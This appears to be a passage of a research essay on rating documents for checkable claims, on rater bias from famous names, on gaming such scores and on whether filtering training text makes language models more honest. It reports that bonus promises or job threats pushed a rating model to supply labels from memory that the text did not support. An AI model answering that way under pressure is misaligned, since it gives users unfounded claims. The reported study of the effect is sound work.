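Having a model read each document once and rate it takes less computing than labelling every claim in a large collection. The model can also use the whole text to work out what a sentence refers to. But a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't show which claims it is based on. A sensible compromise is to rate every document, label the claims in a random sample of a few hundred, and check whether the ratings agree with the labels.

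The fabricated articles in VEX-Bench scored highly on a checkability rubric, so a high rating is not evidence of truth. Raters can also make mistakes when a text leaves something out. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested whether models supply the missing details from memory. They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave each person the name of one of 995 famous people or a similar name that belonged to nobody famous. One text said only that the person had joined a community choir and practised every evening. The models had to label details such as the person's occupation and age, or answer that the text didn't give enough information to decide.

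When a text contradicted what the models knew about the famous person, all three followed the text. When it was silent, one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, often supplied the famous person's details:

| Detail missing from the text | Extra labels from memory, compared with invented names |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 percentage points |
| Age | 14.9 percentage points |
| Country | 6.8 percentage points |

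Almost all of these labels (98.6%) were true of the famous person, so comparing them with an encyclopaedia would not have revealed the error. When the profiles mentioned only hobbies, famous names also raised ratings of leadership ability by 0.22 and 0.28 points out of 10 in two of the models.

The same error seems likely in ratings of checkability, though Wang and Song didn't test these. If an article says that a famous car maker "has set a target for its emissions", a rater that remembers the target and its date might treat the claim as specific. It might then mark down the same sentence about an unknown firm, even though both sentences tell readers equally little. This would bias comparisons between national and local newspapers, because famous organisations appear more often in national ones.

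The instructions can make the model answer from memory more often. Promising it a bonus for every specific label, as opposed to "cannot determine", raised the rate by 12.4 points. Warning it that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project raised the rate by 8.7 points. Adding a sentence to remind the model that the person might only share a famous name removed the problem, as did replacing names with a placeholder, but both had drawbacks for labelling gender.

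Replacing names with placeholders would hide the named sources that a score for accountable writing should count. A scorer could record the sources first, then replace each name with its own label, such as "Person 1" or "Company 2", before rating the claims. The rater could then still tell whether two claims concern the same company.

### Texts that owe nobody a checkable claim

A low score is a fair criticism of a company report, but not of a poem. Novels, philosophical arguments and personal essays also have other purposes, and scoring each of them this way leads to a different error.

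Fiction can score far too high. "Mr Harris caught the 9.40 from Leeds on Tuesday 3 June" has a name, a place, a time and a date, but a novelist who writes it isn't claiming it happened. A program that doesn't separate fiction from factual writing would rate a realistic novel above most newspapers.

Philosophy tends to score too low. No public record could settle "Knowledge requires more than true belief", so readers test it by looking for a counterexample or a flaw in the argument. A careful philosopher who adds "perhaps" would also lose a point for evasion. Personal essays have many exact details that only the author can confirm, like the eleven moths on the ceiling in sentence G.

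A strict extractor would find no claims in a recipe, because instructions such as "Bake for 40 minutes at 180°C" are orders. An annotator could instead treat that instruction as implying that the cake will be done after 40 minutes, just as a rhetorical question can imply a claim.

The obvious remedy is to identify the genre first and give texts like novels no score rather than a score of zero. Another option is to compare each document only with others of its genre, as DeMarco did with length. But this would hide real differences between genres. The most exact horoscope would score the same as the most exact laboratory report. Authors could also exploit the rule, for instance by presenting a company's safety claims as an opinion column.

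### Authors who learn the score

Once a score affects which pages people see, authors have a reason to write to raise it, and this can take little effort. Deleting "quickly" and "excellent" from VAGO's herbal remedy example leaves "To cure Covid-19, one must take a herbal decoction". This raises the ratio from 1/3 to 1, but the advice is just as dangerous.

The four-cell score is harder to manipulate by deleting words, because "The building is a problem" is as indefinite as "The building is a disgrace". But an author can still surround one evasive claim with dozens of dates and street names. Merging repeated claims doesn't help if the details are all different. Labelling the claims that matter to the intended reader would help, because the scorer could then calculate a separate score for them.

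Guélorget, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *Combining vagueness detection with deep learning to identify fake news*, acknowledge that a practised liar could write precisely. They argue that a precise lie takes more effort to keep consistent, whereas a vague one is easy to tell and hard to refute. In about 28,700 articles, they found a correlation of 0.21 between the share of vague sentences and a classifier's verdict that an article was biased. The verdicts came from software, not people. The argument about effort is less convincing now that language models make precise falsehoods easy to produce.

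So far, at least one large propaganda operation has not tried to look precise. Icard and colleagues compared 2,646 articles from a pro-Russian campaign, apparently written by language models, with 2,385 from mainstream French newspapers. Quotations appeared in 11% of the propaganda sentences and 32% of the newspaper sentences. The average objectivity score was 0.55 for the propaganda and 0.74 for the newspapers.

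One article still contained the model's checklist of its instructions, which included condemning the French president, praising Vladimir Putin and not mentioning other media. According to the model's output, it had removed all references to other media, which probably explains some of the missing quotations. The two collections also differ in who wrote them and why, so the gap can't be attributed to dishonesty alone. If the operators learned that a score rewarded names and quotations, they could quickly change the relevant instruction.

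### Selecting training text

Companies that train language models already score web pages on a huge scale, usually with one number for quality or educational value. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) argue in *PROPELLA-1* that a single number hides too much, because a page can be educational and still be full of advertising. They therefore trained the three small propella-1 models to label each document for 18 properties.

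The method rates documents by rubric. Large models first labelled a varied sample of documents, following a manual of about 8,000 words. Three small models then learned to reproduce those labels from a much shorter prompt. The largest has 4 billion parameters and can label a million documents in about ten hours on one modern chip. In one run, almost 4,000 older chips labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours.

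No property measures checkability, hedging or the use of named sources. Several come close, or would affect a selection for accountable writing:

| Property | What the rubric rates | How it differs from checkability |
|---|---|---|
| Information density | How much of the text is new information and not repetition or padding | A list of vague opinions may never repeat itself |
| Reasoning indicators | How much logical argument and explanation there is | A timetable or list of parts gets the lowest value |
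| Commercial bias | How far selling something distorts the text | An advertisement can state an exact price and guarantee |
| Content type | Which of 18 types the text belongs to, such as creative, news report or legal document | Not a measure of checkability, but useful for setting fiction aside |
| Personal information | Whether the text identifies private individuals | Filtering on it could remove articles that name an eyewitness |

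Of the properties in the rubric, information density is the closest to checkability. Its top score requires every sentence to add new information or insight, and the examples include technical specifications and reference works. Selecting for high density and low commercial bias would probably keep many accountable documents, but it would also keep fluent essays that make no firm claims.

Developers have good privacy reasons to filter out pages that contain personal information about private people. Naming a politician or chief executive doesn't trigger the filter's label, but naming a resident who saw the bridge crack would. The filtered collection could then contain plenty of official sources and few ordinary witnesses.

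The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 out of 1 for agreement with Gemini 3 Pro on 3,000 documents. Idahl and colleagues point out that this measures agreement with another model, not with people, and that the two models may make the same errors. They have released more than three billion sets of labels, so other researchers could add a property for definite claims and compare it with the existing 18. They had not yet tested whether filtering on any of the properties improves a model.

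### Does it make a model more honest?

No published study appears to have tested whether selecting training text for checkable claims makes a language model more honest. It might, because a model learns to continue text in the style of its training data, so a model trained on more exact and well-sourced writing might make more claims that users can check.

A strong reason for doubt is that even perfectly calibrated training text could produce an overconfident model. A hedge reflects what its author knew, and the model's knowledge is different. An engineer who measured a crack has good reason to state its width without hedging, but a model that copies the engineer's manner may learn to supply a width whether or not it has any grounds for one.

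The nearest evidence concerns educational filtering. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. Some mixtures used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages strictly filtered for educational value. Fan and colleagues conclude that such filtering can preserve accuracy while weakening the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Designers who check only a filter's effect on accuracy could miss this.

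But their measure of this link is crude. They calculated the correlation, across 20 tests, between a model's accuracy and the average probability it gave to its chosen answers. A model that was 20 percentage points too confident on every test would still have a perfect correlation.

Other studies change the training text in different ways:

- Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added short first-person reflections on values to about 10% of documents. Models that saw them from the start of training put truthfulness and justice first in moral dilemmas, while the others put learning and creativity first. Choosing truthfulness in a dilemma is not the same as admitting ignorance.
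- *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that removing discussions of AI from the training text added little once researchers had inserted documents in which AI behaves well. This suggests that adding good examples may sometimes do more than filtering out bad ones.
- *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) removes incorrect claims from documents, merges the remaining claims, trains models further on the result and measures how often they invent facts. It filters for truth, but researchers could use the same procedure to remove indefinite claims.
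- *PretrainRL* (2026) blames factual errors mainly on imbalance in the training text, where a small number of well-known facts take up most of the space, and not on noisy data. If that is right, removing vague pages would do little for facts that appear only once or twice.

### What a validation would need

Researchers should test the score before anyone trains a model with it. They could give fact-checkers a random sample of claims from high-scoring and low-scoring documents, with half an hour for each claim. If the score works, the checkers should be able to confirm or refute a larger share of the claims from high-scoring documents. Both groups of documents should match in length and genre, since otherwise the test might only show that news reports are easier to check than essays.

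A training experiment would then compare models that differ only in how researchers selected their text:

| Training text | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| High four-cell scores | The method under test |
| Random pages | Shows whether selection has any effect |
| High educational value | Shows whether the method improves on an ordinary quality filter |
| Few hedges | Shows whether crossing hedges with checkability matters |

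The sets should match in size, topic, genre and document length, and every model should receive the same later training. Minder and colleagues offer a useful example for this part, because they kept the data closely matched and the later training identical. Their results also show why testing one size of model isn't enough. On risky choices in the dilemmas, the advantage of adding reflections early in training rather than late grew from about 4 percentage points in their smaller models to 19 in their larger ones. Repeating each run with different random starting values would show how much of a difference is due to chance.

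The outcome measured should be honesty in the model's own answers. Researchers could use Şenol and colleagues' method, which needs no access to the model's internal workings, to test whether it answers "I don't know" to questions about invented entities and later events. They should also include questions the model can answer, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would score perfectly on the others. For both kinds of question, they could compare the model's stated confidence with its share of correct answers.

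Researchers need to check individual claims in longer answers. Suppose a model trained on random pages makes 10 definite claims per answer, 1 of them false, while a model trained on high-scoring pages makes 20, 4 of them false. The second model's answers would probably get a higher four-cell score, even though 20% of its claims are false, compared with 10% of the first model's. Researchers therefore can't judge the resulting model by the same score they used to select its training text. If the new model makes more definite claims but is wrong more often at the same stated confidence, the selection has made it less honest.
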